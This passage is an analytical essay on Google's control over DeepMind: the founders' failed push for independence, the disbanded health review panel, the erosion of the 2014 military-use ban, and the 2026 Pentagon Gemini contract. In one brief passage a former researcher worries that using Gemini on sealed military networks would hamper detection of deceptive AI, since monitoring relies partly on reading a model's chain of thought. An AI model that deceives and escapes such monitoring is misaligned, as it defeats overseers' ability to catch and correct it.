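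The threat still carried some weight because DeepMind's value depended heavily on its people. Google owned the code for AlphaGo, but it also wanted future breakthroughs, and a court could not compel researchers to produce them. OpenAI had shown how quickly people who trusted each other could form a rival. Google could have defeated the founders in court and still lost much of DeepMind's value if its researchers left.

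An example with invented numbers shows how much such a threat could gain the founders. Suppose DeepMind is worth $10 billion to Google if everyone stays. If the founders leave with their closest colleagues, Google keeps something worth $6 billion, and the group that left can build something worth $1 billion after allowing for lawsuits and delay. Staying together is worth $3 billion more than parting. If the two sides share that gain equally, the founders get 1 + ½(10 − 6 − 1) = $2.5 billion in value. A pledge like Hoffman's might double the value of what they could build outside to $2 billion. They would then get 2 + ½(10 − 6 − 2) = $3 billion, even if they never left.

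But the threat does not determine the form of that value. Google could supply it as salaries, computers, a bigger research budget or freedom from product deadlines, all of which it could later reduce. Giving up residual control over DeepMind would have cost Google far more, because it might one day have affected the whole $10 billion. It therefore made sense for Google to be generous with everything except control, which is roughly what happened. Tim Smith of the news site Sifted wrote after the ChatGPT boom that DeepMind had until recently operated "largely independently", with the freedom to pursue research that had no immediate use.

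### Google's case for refusing

Google had bought DeepMind fairly and paid in full. Hassabis held 21% of the company at the time of the sale, a stake worth about $137 million if the price was $650 million. The founders had sold the right to decide DeepMind's future and were now asking for it back without offering to return the money. Google had also covered the lab's losses. According to The Verge's summary of Olson's report, Google told DeepMind that a non-profit structure made no sense given how much it had invested.

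Google's past spending on DeepMind was, on its own, a weak reason to refuse it independence, since refusing would not get the money back. Google's dependence on DeepMind's technology was a better reason. In terms of the earlier example, Google would have become a factory that gave away its mine and then had to negotiate for coal. An exclusive licence would have helped, but no licence drafted in 2018 could have anticipated everything Google would need from AI five years later.

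Events made this argument look stronger. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Google feared for its search business. If DeepMind had been independent by then, Google would have had to ask a board it did not control to change the lab's priorities quickly for commercial reasons. The charter might have required that board to refuse. British filings also support the point about customers, since all of DeepMind's revenue in the five years to 2024, more than $7.8 billion, came from within Alphabet.

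Independence was also far from certain to make DeepMind safer. The founders believed Google's need for profit was a danger, but a lab without shareholders can still be reckless or too confident in its own judgement. Around 2019, according to people familiar with the episode, OpenAI proposed that whichever lab came close to AGI should tell the other, and the two should then work together. Hassabis preferred to continue alone. He may have had good reasons to distrust OpenAI, but his refusal suggests he wanted freedom from Google more than he wanted outsiders to check DeepMind.

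These arguments justify keeping ownership, but they do not explain why Google gave outsiders no power. It could have kept every share and every product right and still given an independent body a veto over a short list of uses, such as weapons. Google would have given up much less than under a global interest company, and the arrangement would have been closer to what the founders said Google had agreed to in 2014. The founders may share some of the blame, because by asking for the whole lab they turned a question about oversight into one about ownership, on which Google had the stronger case.

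### The end of the talks, 2019 to 2021

Two changes in December 2019 weakened the founders' position. Suleyman, who later co-founded the start-up Inflection, announced that he was leaving DeepMind for a policy job at Google. In the same week Pichai, already chief executive of Google, replaced Page as chief executive of Alphabet. The founders could no longer hope, as they could in 2015, that Page would overrule Pichai's objection.

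DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over, according to The Verge's summary of Olson's report. The Advanced Technology Review Council, the executive-dominated board mentioned earlier, would now oversee the lab's work. It was reportedly Google's "highest review board".

DeepMind's spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures over the years and had kept "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". It apparently did have operational autonomy, in that Hassabis could usually choose his projects and staff without asking Alphabet for permission. But this was only an internal policy, so he had to rely mostly on trust, which he has since argued matters more than structures.

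The founders' six years of negotiation were probably not a complete waste. The talks may have helped protect DeepMind's freedom while they lasted, because Google had a reason to show that the lab could do well without a separation. During this period, DeepMind also published AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, while a more impatient owner might have moved those researchers to advertising.

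### The merger with Google Brain

DeepMind kept its operational autonomy until Google needed it for its own products. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's US-based AI research group. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, describe the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, a message to staff that DeepMind published, Hassabis (2023) presented the merger as a way to accelerate progress and build more capable systems "safely and responsibly".

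The merger subordinated DeepMind to Google, but it also gave Hassabis far more influence over Google's products than he could have had from outside. He became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which put him in charge of Brain's researchers as well as his own, and he led the development of Gemini, Google's most important family of models. If his aim was to make sure that careful people built AGI, running Google's whole AI effort might well have been more useful than running an independent lab with a tenth of the computing power.

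But Hassabis's authority came with his job. Pichai could narrow it or give it to someone else, whereas he could not have dismissed the directors of a global interest company. Hassabis's priorities also had to change. In a 2024 documentary he recalled that joining Google had allowed DeepMind to "run independently, in London" and "not deal with products". The same year, Google moved the team behind its Gemini chatbot app into his unit, which gave DeepMind a consumer product with deadlines and direct competitors. Google's *The AI opportunity* explains that the move was meant to speed up the release of new models.

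Publishing research became harder as well. In 2017 Google Brain had openly published the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and making researchers persuade more colleagues before publishing. The company replied that its policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

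Competition probably explains DeepMind's secrecy better than the merger does, since OpenAI had also stopped revealing how it built its best models. An independent DeepMind might have become secretive too, perhaps for safety reasons. But its own board would have made that choice, under a charter, and could have weighed the benefit to other scientists against something other than Google's lead over its rivals.

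Google kept reorganizing the unit. Google's 2024 memo *Building for our AI future* presented further changes to its model-building and responsible-AI teams as a continuation of the merger. In June 2025 Pichai made Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, Google's chief AI architect as well. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that he would answer directly to Pichai in this role. Kavukcuoglu, one of Hassabis's senior deputies, therefore also reported to Hassabis's own boss.

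Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Kavukcuoglu took over the unit as a senior vice president under Pichai, according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). Google did not appoint a new chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026) that the changes meant a loss of independence and a shift of power from London to California. One called them a "small step" in a longer trend. A Google spokesperson disputed this, telling Nolan that DeepMind would keep its separate leadership, research autonomy and London presence.

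Hassabis may well have wanted the change. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said that nobody had pushed him out and that he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. Even so, his departure shows the weakness of relying on one person's authority, because DeepMind had no charter or outside directors to preserve whatever independence he had maintained.

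Within weeks, Google planned another change to the unit. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google would move a team of about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbyists. Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. The move might be harmless, but Google's management could order it without the consent of anyone outside the company.

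On the day Hassabis stepped aside, Pichai announced that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving to start Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation. Google would invest in it and supply its computing. Dean said the new company could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). DeepMind's founders had wanted a similar arrangement, with Google's money and computers but not its full control. Google could grant this to Dean much more easily because he was starting a new company and Google was keeping Gemini.

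## The outside reviewers of DeepMind's health work, 2016 to 2019

While DeepMind's founders negotiated privately with Google over control of the lab, they also made public promises to British hospitals and patients. DeepMind Health, a unit founded in February 2016, promised to keep medical records separate from Google and appointed outsiders to review its conduct. These promises are easier to judge than those made in the 2014 sale because DeepMind and its reviewers published most of the important documents.

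### Streams and the Royal Free's patient records

The unit's main product was Streams, a phone app for spotting acute kidney injury, which often causes no symptoms until the damage is serious. Suleyman and King (2017) explained in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned* that the app automatically checked test results and alerted the right doctor or nurse. Streams applied a standard formula from the NHS, Britain's public health service, and contained no AI.

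Clinicians at the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, approached DeepMind in July 2015. That autumn the trust sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients for testing an app. The first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) says that the trust's original agreement was with Google UK, not DeepMind. New Scientist criticised the arrangement in April 2016, and that November the trust replaced the original agreement with a clearer one, signed with DeepMind itself.

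In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. In the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the commissioner said patients would not reasonably have expected the hospital to use their information this way. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2017) reported breaches of at least four of the Act's principles. The ICO asked the hospital to establish a proper legal basis for the project and commission an audit, but did not fine it. A fine would have required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress, which would have been hard to show, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017).

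The ICO ruled against the Royal Free and not DeepMind because the hospital was the data controller, the party that decides what personal data is for, and so carried the main legal responsibility under data law. DeepMind was a data processor, which handles data on the controller's instructions. It still admitted that it had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS" and had paid too little attention to patients and the public.

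### What DeepMind said about Google

Suleyman wrote in 2016 that at no stage would patient data "ever be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". A news article reposted to a mailing list under the title *I guess we could always simply leave this all up to Google* dates the pledge to July, when the Royal Free's agreement was still with Google UK. The unit's website later carried a similar assurance.

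This was a public statement, usually the weakest form of promise. The hospitals' contracts were stronger but narrower. They allowed DeepMind to use records only as the hospitals instructed, but did not stop Alphabet from moving DeepMind's staff and products to Google.

### A panel with access but no veto

DeepMind Health announced a panel of independent reviewers when it launched. Suleyman chose the nine members himself, looking for people with relevant expertise who "could be angry and critical". None had worked with him before. They included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge. The members elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as their chair.

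DeepMind paid the reviewers nothing at first, to signal their independence. It gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to raise the budget. The reviewers did not have to sign non-disclosure agreements, saw unredacted contracts and could speak freely to the press. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, urged other companies to copy the arrangement.

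The panel was much better designed than the secret ethics board that met at SpaceX, because the public knew who the reviewers were and could read what they found. But the reviewers could only make recommendations. They could not block a contract, stop a transfer of the business or keep the panel open if DeepMind wanted to close it.

By the second year some reviewers could not afford to keep working for free, and the panel negotiated new terms. Each member would receive £6,157 a year, or about £55,000 for all nine, with extra for the chair. The reviewers would give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. DeepMind's head of applied AI, the post Suleyman held, would have the final say on new members. The payments and notice period were sensible, but control over appointments meant DeepMind could keep difficult reviewers off the panel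 without drawing attention.

### What the reviewers found

The panel published its first report within days of the ICO's ruling. A lawyer it had hired concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor and found no evidence that the company had broken its contracts or breached confidence. He also thought DeepMind had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its other data. Security consultants found eleven weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. Other specialists found that clinicians could not use the app's screen while wearing surgical gloves.

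The report's main criticisms were that the original Royal Free agreement had been unclear and that DeepMind had not properly explained its relationship with Google to the public. Quartz complained that the reviewers, despite their special access, did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data.

In its second report, published in June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked whether Alphabet, which owned the unit, could order DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, and whether a new chief executive could drop its commitments. The panel urged DeepMind Health to find ways of "entrenching its separation from Alphabet" and to make its public promises dependable even where the law did not enforce them. It also noted that a breast-screening project would use Google's cloud, which some people might think already broke the website's assurance.

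King (2018) replied in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, promising to explain the contracts more clearly and keep publishing them. He did not take up the proposal to entrench the unit's separation. He could hardly have carried it out himself, since Alphabet owned the unit and DeepMind's founders were still trying to win similar protection for the whole lab.

### The transfer to Google Health

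On 13 November 2018, five months after the second report, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They called this a "major milestone" and said Google's scale would help the app reach patients around the world. The team would stay in London but belong to Google Health, a new unit in California.

DeepMind also confirmed it would wind up the panel. A spokesperson said that the reviewers had overseen "a UK entity" and were unlikely to suit a global effort, according to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, a reprint of a Financial Times article. That was a poor reason to have no reviewers, since Google could have added some from other countries. Google announced no plans for a similar panel or for publishing its NHS contracts as DeepMind had, Medical Device Network reported. The spokesperson's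 explanation may also be incomplete, because Flipboard's *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements*, an extract from a Wall Street Journal story, mentions disagreements about the panel's effectiveness.

Julia Powles, a privacy researcher who had followed the Royal Free deal closely, called the transfer "trust demolition", Gizmodo Australia reported. She told the Financial Times she had always said that the promise was meaningless without a contract. Sam Smith of the campaign group medConfidential told The Verge (2018) that DeepMind had insisted it would not give data to Google, but that this had not covered Alphabet giving Google the whole health unit.

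DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data. Dominic King, who led the Streams team, said the contracts had not moved "at this stage" and would not move without the hospitals' consent, according to Digital Health's *Royal Free* (2018). The Royal Free also said nothing would change unless it agreed. Huppert, by then the panel's former chair, told the Financial Times he was confident Google would handle the data judiciously.

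Whether DeepMind broke its promise depends partly on how one reads it. The critics' reading is more natural, because Suleyman had ruled out any association with Google's products and Streams was about to become one. If he meant only that Google would not merge medical records with people's accounts or use them for advertising, the critics offered no evidence that Google had done either. The hospitals' consent made the transfer lawful, but Suleyman had not said that the promise would lapse if they agreed.

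DeepMind's plans for its medical research changed as well. In November 2018 The Verge reported that the pure research, such as work on detecting eye disease, would stay under DeepMind's control. In September 2019 DeepMind (2019) announced that the move was complete and that its research partnerships with Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London Hospitals would continue within Google Health too. DeepMind had probably not made a binding promise to keep the research under its control, but the plan to do so lasted less than a year.

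### What the contracts and data law protected

Under their contracts, the hospitals had to agree before Google could take over the work, which helped delay completion of the transfer by ten months. Five NHS trusts, including the Royal Free, moved their agreements to Google, according to Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019). Silicon UK's *Google Completes Integration of DeepMind Health* reported that Yeovil District Hospital declined and ended a contract that still had years to run, citing a lack of need for the service, not privacy.

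The Data Protection Act also continued to apply, and Google could not remove this check as it could the reviewers' panel. The hospitals remained the data controllers, so Google had to follow their instructions just as DeepMind had. The ICO also said it expected the measures from its audits to stay in place, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*.

These protections had a serious limit because they belonged to the hospitals, not the patients. The Royal Free had failed to tell 1.6 million people how it was using their records. A hospital also has its own reasons to accept a new supplier, especially if its nurses like the app and would lose it if the hospital refused. In 2018 the reviewers had warned DeepMind against creating this kind of dependence by locking hospitals into its systems.

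No hospital contract is known to have required DeepMind to keep the panel. In 2016, when it badly needed the hospitals' trust, DeepMind could easily have accepted a clause making independent review a condition of the service. The hospitals could later have insisted that Google accept the same clause.

### Sergey Brin's objection

Mallaby reports that Sergey Brin objected to outside oversight because outsiders given a platform use it for their own ends. The worry is reasonable, because a reviewer may become famous by finding a scandal but attracts little attention by quietly approving a product. The reviewer also loses nothing if unfair criticism delays something useful. Brin had himself seen Elon Musk sit on DeepMind's ethics board while preparing to fund a rival.

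The health panel's reports give this argument only modest support. The reviewers did stretch their role in 2018, when they wrote twelve principles for health technology companies in general, covering matters as far from patient data as taxes and the living wage, and made "no apology" for wanting other firms to improve. News coverage could also make their criticism sound harsher. Lovett's headline, *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat*, stressed the danger of monopoly, although the reviewers had also praised DeepMind for making its systems work with competitors' products.

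Most of what the reviewers published, however, was dull but useful. They praised DeepMind's security, cleared it of breaching confidence and followed up on their earlier recommendations. Their most pointed question was whether Alphabet could override the unit's promises, and within months it proved to be the right one. Huppert could easily have attacked Google when DeepMind closed the panel, but he reassured patients instead.

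The reviewers may have had a stronger incentive to be too gentle than too harsh. Suleyman had picked them, DeepMind paid their costs, and under the 2018 terms it controlled who joined. Careless hostility might have won the reviewers publicity, but it would also have put their access at risk. The panel wrote in its first report that it would deserve no public trust if people saw its members as "uncritical cheerleaders".

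Google's external advisory council of 2019 was a more spectacular failure, but it offers little evidence of what outsiders do with a platform. Google announced it on 26 March and cancelled it on 4 April, before the members could review anything. Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, resigned after four days because he did not think it was the right forum for the work. Thousands of Google employees then circulated a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her comments on transgender people and immigration, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. Inquirer's *Google Breaks up Artificial Intelligence Ethics Board* (2019) reported that the choice of a drone company executive also revived concerns about military AI.

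Most of the pressure came from inside Google, and Acquisti gave up his platform instead of exploiting it. This weakens the argument that the dispute supports Brin because people fought over the seats as political prizes. Another member, Joanna Bryson, defended having a politically diverse council and doubted that Google wanted it just for show, according to KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. Google had chosen contentious members without first securing its employees' support, and it abandoned the whole council when it could have replaced some members.

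Brin's concern supports careful rules for outside reviewers better than it supports excluding them. A company can screen reviewers for conflicts of interest, limit what they review and ask for time to correct errors before they publish. DeepMind's health panel already declared its members' interests and had accepted a notice period. Google's executives also had interests, including a commercial reason to expand Streams, and after the panel closed, no comparable outside group publicly checked how they pursued them.

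## The ban on military use, from the 2014 sale to the 2026 Pentagon contract

Google's promise to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use outlasted the ethics board and the health reviewers. Google gave up little by keeping it at first, because DeepMind mostly built game-playing programs and research systems that armed forces had no urgent need for. By 2026 the lab was building Google's Gemini models, and the US Department of Defense wanted them for classified work.

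### How far the 2014 condition reached

According to Hassabis, the sale agreement ruled out "military or intelligence purposes", but *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google* (New York Times, 2018) described the term as a ban on military or surveillance use. That article is the best evidence that the ban covered surveillance, which most other accounts of the sale leave out.

Both versions apply to DeepMind's technology, which became harder to define over time. In 2014 it meant the work of one small London company. Gemini came from DeepMind after its merger with Google Brain, which had never been subject to the condition. On a plain reading, the ban covers Gemini because DeepMind produced it. Google's lawyers could reply that the agreement covered only what the company Google bought in 2014 had made, much as Brock's lawyers did in the hypothetical sale of Alder. No one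 has reported that Google made this argument, or that a former shareholder sued and forced it to.

### The promises of 2018

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. DeepMind's executives said they completely opposed military and surveillance work, and the lab's staff joined the protests against the contract. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

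Google published its AI Principles that June, ruling out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, among other applications. But Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, as *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* reported. The principles therefore banned fewer military uses than the 2014 condition. A search-and-rescue system for the US Navy that used DeepMind's technology would have complied with the principles but broken the promise made at the sale.

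But the principles were public and covered all of Google. Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract later that year, and Alex Turner, the former DeepMind research scientist, attributes that decision to the principles.

In July 2018 DeepMind and its three founders signed a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. They promised to "neither participate in nor support" the making, sale or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, also signed. The pledge did not mention ordinary surveillance, and it allowed weapons that a person controls. Unlike a company policy, it was the signers' own promise, so Google could not release them from it, but nobody could sue them for breaking it.

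### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis announced the change himself, in a blog post written with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. The wording changed as follows:

- **2018:** Google would not pursue weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".
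- **2025:** Google would apply "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with its users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

An employee could compare a proposed contract with the 2018 list and object that the work was on the list. The 2025 text leaves much more to management's judgement, and international law permits most weapons. The Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reported Hassabis and Manyika's explanation that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018. Hassabis also argued that Google had to work with governments for democratic values to prevail. The company was entitled to make the change because the principles were an internal policy. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that introduced the new text, says that the company regularly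 reviews and updates its policies.

Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replied that Hassabis had announced the changes himself, so the two statements could not both be true. Hassabis may have meant the general test in the 2018 principles, under which Google would take on risky work only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. That test did survive, and he still describes the company's standard in nearly those words. But the bans existed for cases in which managers might talk themselves into finding large benefits, and removing them changed the principles in any ordinary sense.

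### The Pentagon contract

In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In a memo of 9 January 2026, it gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept any-lawful-use contracts, which let the government use an AI system for any purpose the law allows. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged the label in court.

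Google agreed in late April. The Information, a technology news site, disclosed the terms, citing one person familiar with them, and The Jerusalem Post carried Reuters' summary. Google had amended its existing contract so that the Pentagon could use Gemini on classified networks, where the military does work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. The main terms were these:

- The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose".
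- The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google has no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".
- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Reuters could not verify the report, but a source confirmed the "all lawful use" term to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

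If the 2014 condition covered Gemini, Google had probably broken it by 2025, when it signed the original contract. In the 2026 amendment, Google gave up its power to refuse particular uses, so it could not keep any version of the promise.

### Whether the limits bind the Pentagon

Experts who have examined the reported wording of Google's contract think it does not oblige the Pentagon to respect the limits on weapons and surveillance. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, cites Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, who said OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance and Google's did not. As Bullock reads Google's terms, the government can do anything lawful, and Google must remove any safeguard that gets in its way. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future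 of Intelligence called Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Axios reported that OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms.

The wording supports their view. To create a duty, lawyers normally write "shall not" or "must not", while "should not" usually expresses an expectation. The phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the clause does not even discourage supervised mass surveillance. The clause also does not protect people outside the United States. US agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and have an AI system combine it into profiles of individuals, according to legal experts cited by Nolan.

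Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider said the company remained committed to a "consensus" that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google may be sincere, but the Pentagon will be using Gemini. A judge could perhaps use the contract's "should not" sentence to interpret an unclear term elsewhere in it. But Google has no veto, so it is hard to see what it could ask the judge to order.

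The main reason for caution is that Google's full contract is not public. Bullock warned that OpenAI had published only part of its own contract, so other clauses might undermine its guarantee. Google's contract could also contain protections that nobody has leaked, though the company has had strong reason to mention them.

Google may also be unable to see how the Pentagon uses Gemini. Managers reassured staff that the military would get only "API access", meaning that it would send requests to the model without holding a copy. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner guesses that Google will install servers inside the military's sealed network, where Google staff could not read the requests. He also worries that this would make deceptive AI harder to detect. Google's plans for detecting it rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the working notes it produces on the way to an answer.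 In a sealed network, only military staff could do this, and they may not have the training.

### Google's defence and the drone contest

Google told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. It could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. If Google had refused, the Pentagon would have used those companies' models, just as it found Palantir to take over Maven. Refusing also carried a risk of retaliation, as Anthropic had found. These are serious arguments for changing a policy, but weaker ones for breaking a promise Google made in order to buy a company. Such a promise is useful only if it holds when the buyer has good commercial reasons to break it.

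The best evidence that Google still limits its military work is its withdrawal from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would turn spoken commands into instructions for drone swarms. Google told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was withdrawing, and cited a lack of resources. Tom's Hardware reported that internal records seen by Bloomberg showed the withdrawal followed an ethics review.

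So Google's internal review can apparently stop a project, at least when the project is obviously a weapon. It works much less well for a contract that allows any lawful use, because the reviewers do not know which uses they are approving. Turner makes this point about Hassabis's test of weighing benefits against harms, which Google cannot apply to uses it never learns about. By citing resources in its official explanation, Google avoided offending a customer but set no public precedent that its employees could rely on next time.

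### Turner's proposed review body

Turner spent about two months trying to prevent the deal. He thought Google could replace a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few stars, so he focused on Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini. In late February more than 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to stand up for them. In March Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that Google employees' signatures added to some officials' doubts about whether the company would stick to a deal.

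Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal, partly so that Dean would have something specific to ask Pichai for. It contained contract language on weapons and surveillance and set up a review body, which would work as follows:

1. The chief scientist would appoint the body, which would have seven seats, two of them for Google Cloud, the division that sells to governments.
2. Members would review sensitive contracts and advise the chief scientist and Pichai in private. They would sit out reviews of their own deals and could delay a contract by ten days at most.
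3. Pichai could overrule the body, but a yearly report would tell all of Google's AI employees that he had done so.
4. Google could abolish the body only after giving notice and disclosing any unresolved findings.

Under the earlier comparison of promises, the proposal was an internal policy with more serious consequences for breaking it. Management would have kept the final decision, and no outsider could have sued to enforce the policy. But Google could not have let the body quietly lapse, as it did the 2015 ethics board. The proposal's weakest point was its reliance on the chief scientist to choose good members, which Turner acknowledged.

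Dean did not take up the idea when he and Turner had lunch on 17 March. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Their junior colleagues seemed enthusiastic but said a response would take months. The senior staff never gave Turner an assessment, and Google signed the Pentagon contract a few weeks later. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, so they could have helped only if Google had been willing to refuse the contract.

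### Letters and resignations

On the day Google amended the contract, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse classified work. By early May it had about 1,000 signatures, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan. The Maven petition had about four times as many. The researcher said many colleagues had not heard of the deal, because Google never announced it internally. Laura Nolan (not the reporter), who resigned from Google over Maven, said the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power.

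Few people are publicly known to have resigned over the contract. Turner left on 9 June without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, also resigned, saying that management had "lost its moral compass". Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, stopped working the day after the deal became public, used sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she also objected to Google's work for Israel's military. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several workers in October, including some who had recently left DeepMind.

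Dean left Google in August and has not publicly given the contract as a reason. Turner praised him for honouring the 2018 pledge but acknowledged that no public information linked his departure to the deal. Google is investing in his new company, Discovery Loop, so it seems less likely that he left in protest, though he could have had several motives.

Whether the signers who stayed have broken the pledge depends on what "support" means. They could say that Google's contract merely fails to forbid autonomous weapons. The researcher who spoke to Nolan also noted that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run inside a drone. But a model can choose targets from a distant data centre, and the Pentagon openly wants autonomous weapons. Turner thinks the signers should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold it, or quit. Asking them to explain seems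 fair even if he is wrong that they broke the pledge.

### The union application

Some DeepMind staff in London began organising a union after the 2025 revision. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Only staff who had already joined the union voted. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize". It then refused voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

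The talks produced no agreement. On 12 November the union and another, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order an employer to recognise a union. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, whose result would bind Google. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a report in WIRED, puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000. Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

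As of 1 December the vote had not taken place, and nobody had announced a date. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, gives a somewhat larger figure of 1,200 staff and reports that the organisers hope for a turnout above half. The organisers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds and plan to demand that Google end its contracts with the US and Israeli militaries.

A recognised union would be the first body at DeepMind since Google bought it that had legal rights and that Google could not simply close. But it might have no say over the contracts. According to Steinhorn, Google argues that staff can bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. British law gives this argument considerable support, because recognition ordered by the committee covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to discuss more. The union's influence over military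 work would therefore depend mostly on how much Google feared losing researchers it could not easily replace.

That fear may already have had some effect. Liguori published her employment contract, which barred her for life from criticising DeepMind, and the company is now considering changing the clause in existing contracts.

### Hassabis's case for influence

Hassabis has an argument for relying on people inside the company, which he developed after Pichai refused to let DeepMind separate from Google. It goes roughly like this:

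1. In a crisis, an oversight board "probably wouldn't do the right thing".
2. Rules fixed in advance draw the lines in the wrong places, because nobody can foresee the situations that will matter.
3. A trusted person inside the company can judge each situation as it arises.
4. So it is better to build trust and keep a seat "at the table" than to negotiate for formal powers.

The first premise has some support. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. DeepMind's boards are weaker evidence because they had few or no formal powers, so their failure shows little about boards with such powers.

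Hassabis's critics tend to underrate the second premise. Even if Google had never revised its 2018 principles, it could have argued that Gemini was a general-purpose product whose "principal purpose" was not to injure anyone, and signed the same contract. The drafters had been thinking of weapons, whereas the Pentagon was buying a chatbot. The broader 2014 condition would have ruled out the contract, at least if it covered Gemini. A simple ban is more likely than a carefully qualified one to still apply when the technology changes, although it also blocks harmless work.

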